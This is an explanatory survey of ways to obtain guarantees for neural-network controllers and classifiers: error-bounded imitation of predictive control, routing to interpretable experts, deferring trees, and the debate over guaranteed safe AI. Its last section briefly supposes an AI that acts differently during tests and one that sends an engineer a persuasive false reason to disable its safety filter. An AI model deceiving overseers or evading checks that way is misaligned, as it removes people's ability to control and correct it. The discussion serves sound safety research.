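When a system's equations are unknown, engineers can learn a model from data. *A neural network-based approach to hybrid systems identification for control* (Fabiani, Stellato and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on recorded states, actions and next states to produce a continuous piecewise-affine model. The model's structure lets a controller search for good actions without mixed-integer programming, though the search may find only a local optimum. Transferring a guarantee from a learned model to the real system also requires a bound on the model's error.

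Karg and Lucia propose a statistical check for cases where a safe set is too hard to compute or the model is only approximate. They run the controller in a detailed simulator from n random starting states and count how often it stays within the limits. The chance that the observed rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). It takes about 26,500 runs to be 99% confident that the two rates differ by less than one percentage point, and 2.6 million for a tenth of a point. The result applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution, not to every state, and it depends on the simulator's accuracy.

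### Replacing a proven controller with a network

A network can also inherit a guarantee by staying close to a controller that already has one. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, train a ReLU network to imitate model predictive control of a linear system. The exact controller is piecewise-affine, and so is the difference between it and the network. They prove that two properties of this error are enough for stability:

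1. If the largest error is below a certain limit, the system stays within its permitted states and settles into a small area around the target.
2. If the error also changes slowly enough near the target, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is below a second limit, the system converges to the target itself.

The example system shows why both are needed. Its controller applies −0.7x near the target, x = 0, and a push of 0.7 towards it further out. Suppose a network's action is always within 0.05 of the controller's. From x = 3, the next state is at most 1.2·3 − 0.7 + 0.05 = 2.95, so the state still moves towards the target. Near the target, each step leaves at most half the distance plus 0.05, so the state gets to within about 0.1 of the target but may not converge to it. If the network's error near the target is also at most 0.4 times the distance to it, each step leaves at most 0.5 + 0.4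 = 0.9 of the distance, and the state converges to the target.

Fabiani and Goulart find the largest error by encoding the network's on/off units and the conditions for an optimal plan in one mixed-integer linear program. The method doesn't need to list the exact controller's regions. They tested it on six arrangements of two to four masses connected by springs, with four to eight state variables and up to three actions. Each network had 40 to about 70 hidden units.

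| Case | Regions of the exact controller | Largest error (limit) | Lipschitz constant of the error (limit) | Time for both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2,235 | 0.002 (1.52) | 0.17 (0.19) | 22 s |
| b | 9,161 | 0.007 (1.78) | 0.02 (0.21) | 225 s |
| c | not found in an hour | 0.283 (1.00) | 1.49 (0.14) | 24 min |
| d | not found in an hour | 0.009 (0.72) | 0.04 (0.12) | 14 min |
| e | not found in an hour | 0.007 (0.71) | 0.001 (0.12) | 19 min |
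| f | not found in an hour | 0.031 (0.47) | 0.80 (0.10) | 58 min |

All six networks met the first condition and four met both. In cases c and f, the proof shows only that the system settles near the target, although the networks did just as well in simulation. In four cases, the method analysed a network whose exact counterpart was too large to compute in an hour. This makes the design attractive where an explicit table is impractical.

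The published proofs for the certificates are not fully rigorous, because Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the quantities behind the first limit numerically, including the set of starting states that the guarantee covers. They also chose a setting that tolerates large errors but guarantees only very slow convergence. The time needed grew quickly with the number of actions, and the networks were tiny by modern standards.

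Like the safety filter, the method assumes known equations. In a later paper, the same two researchers covered linear systems whose coefficients can vary within known ranges. They guarantee that the system ends up in an area around the target, but not that it reaches the target exactly. Their review of earlier work describes another approach, in which the original controller is designed to tolerate a certain error in its actions and a network is then trained to stay within that tolerance. The researchers who took this approach checked whether the network did so by sampling, so their guarantee is probabilistic.

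### Sending only some inputs to readable experts

The designs so far use the network for every input. Routing gives some inputs to readable models and leaves the rest to a network, as in Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*. They call their method Route, Interpret, Repeat. It starts with a trained image classifier and a set of concepts, which are attributes that people can name, such as grey legs on a bird. The method predicts the concepts from the classifier's features and then repeats three steps:

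1. Train a selector and a readable expert together. The selector decides from the concepts which images the expert should handle.
2. Train the expert to reproduce the network's answers on those images, using logical rules about the concepts.
3. Adjust the last layers of the network to cover what remains, and start again with that network.

It stops when the experts cover at least 90% of the images or when the remaining network becomes too inaccurate. These experts give logical rules as explanations instead of the affine formulas of the earlier linear experts, but the same questions about the gate arise.

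The table gives accuracy for the birds and animals and AUC for the medical images.

| Task | Original network | Share covered by experts | Experts, covered images | Experts and remaining network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, ResNet | 0.88 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 200 bird species, transformer | 0.92 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet | 0.89 | 91% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Animals, transformer | 0.99 | 94% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
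| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.96 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions (SIIM-ISIC) | 0.85 | 94% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Fluid in chest X-rays | 0.91 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts do not compromise the original network's performance. This conclusion is generous, because the complete system scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower than the original network on every task, and the experts' own scores leave out the hardest images. In the first row, an overall accuracy of 0.84 implies that the remaining network got only about two thirds of its images right, though rounding makes this figure uncertain by almost ten percentage points. The original network also did badly on these images, so the system lacks readable explanations for the inputs where users most need them.

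### How coverage and the gate limit a guarantee

Suppose the experts handle 90% of inputs and have been proven never to make a certain kind of dangerous error. The proof doesn't cover the other 10%, which the remaining network handles. If the network makes that error on 5% of its inputs, the whole system makes it on 0.5% of all inputs. That is a tenfold reduction if the network was equally unreliable everywhere, but the whole system still isn't guaranteed to avoid the error.

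Partial coverage is worse for a system that makes many decisions in a row. If each decision has an independent 90% chance of being covered, the chance that all are covered is 35% for ten decisions and about 1 in 38,000 for 100. Even at 98% coverage, the chance for 100 decisions is still only 13%. Coverage can also fall after deployment if the mix of inputs changes, and an attacker could choose inputs that go to the network.

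A proof about an expert also doesn't cover inputs that the gate might send elsewhere. Suppose an expert's answer provably stays the same when the concept scores change by up to 0.3, but a change of 0.1 could make the gate choose the network. The guarantee for the whole system then extends only to 0.1, unless someone also verifies the network. If a network with Lipschitz constant L = 2 computes the concept scores from an image, the Lipschitz theorem halves the radius to 0.05 for changes in the image. In general, the radius is the smaller of the expert's and the gate's, divided by L.

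In Route, Interpret, Repeat, every selector is a neural network. An image reaches the sixth expert only if the first five selectors reject it and the sixth accepts it, so a certificate for that expert has to cover all six selectors and the concept predictor.

In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) make the gate readable by using a tree in which each leaf either predicts a class or defers to a black box. A leaf defers if the black box's errors on the leaf's training examples, plus a penalty of λ per example, total less than the leaf's own errors. Suppose a leaf has 100 examples and gets 12 wrong, while the black box gets 5 wrong. At λ = 0.05, the total for deferring is 5 + 5 = 10, which is less than 12, so the leaf defers. At λ = 0.1, the total is 15, so the leaf makes its own prediction.

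The simplest way to build such a tree is to grow an ordinary one and then decide which leaves should defer. On 15 real datasets, this method did about as well on average as two methods that account for deferral while growing the tree. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the simple method's error rate is at most 12.5 percentage points above the best possible at the same coverage. The bound assumes that the original tree is as good as possible without deferral and that the black box is equally accurate everywhere. Accounting for deferral while growing the tree helped on artificial data where the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

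They also tried the method on the 200 bird species. A tree of depth eight, using yes/no concepts, matched a standard concept-based model while covering 57% of the images. The standard model also predicts concepts, but it then chooses the species with a network of about 60,000 parameters. Ghosh and colleagues reached much higher coverage, at 90%. The two studies used different networks and accuracy targets, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from requiring a readable gate.

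The tree makes verification easier because each path tests at most eight of the 112 concepts. To prove that the answer stays the same when an image changes slightly, it is enough to certify the predictions of the concepts on that image's path. But a network still makes those predictions from pixels, and Schwartz and colleagues did not certify it. Their tree does guarantee that any two images that follow the same path to a predicting leaf get the same answer.

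### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The control guarantees above require a model of the system, a definition of safety and, for a filter, a safe fallback action. These are available for a car or a set of springs with at most eight state variables. Researchers disagree about whether similar guarantees are possible for general-purpose AI, such as a system that writes software or gives advice.

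David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue for AI systems with formal safety guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may prove only an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that testing is not enough for powerful systems, because nobody can test every situation and a capable system might behave differently during tests. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

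Much of this case rests on the idea behind the safety filter, which is that nobody has to understand the AI's internals if every action must pass a check by a much simpler program. An untrusted AI could even write the proof, since a small, trusted program can check it.

Andrew Dickson replies in detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof concerns a model of the world, and he argues that no adequate model exists for the threats that worry people most. For instance, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body, which is far beyond current biology. Even with a good model, one would need detailed measurements of the current state of the world, and someone would have to keep inspecting the physical system to make sure the proof still applied to it.

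Proponents respond that a world model can include its own uncertainty, just as a cautious proof for the example system covers a range of coefficients. This works, but the guarantee covers fewer states as the uncertainty grows. If the coefficient is known to be at most 1.2, a push of 0.7 can hold any state between −3.5 and 3.5. If it is known only to be at most 2, the same push can guarantee safety only between −0.7 and 0.7. A world model that allowed for everything people might do with an AI's advice could rule out nearly all useful advice.

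Defining safety raises a similar problem. A car's safety limits are inequalities in its speed and turning rate, but there is no accepted formula for whether a conversation harms someone. Proponents can avoid this problem by starting with narrower tasks. The Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple developed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, targets uses such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have models and safety limits. Critics can accept such projects and still doubt that they lead to guarantees for an AI that can do almost anything.

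The two sides disagree least about software, where the rules of the programming language provide most of the world model. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI is reducing the effort this kind of work takes. Schwartz and colleagues, for example, used AI to help derive their bound on deferring trees. Easier proofs strengthen the case for verifying software, but they don't provide the missing model of biology or human behaviour.

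The disagreement is therefore largely about how many of the dangerous actions an AI could take would both go through a check and have consequences people can model. A filter on a grid controller can examine every switching command, but it can't stop the same AI from sending an engineer a persuasive but false reason to turn the filter off, unless messages also go through a check and someone can specify which ones are safe.
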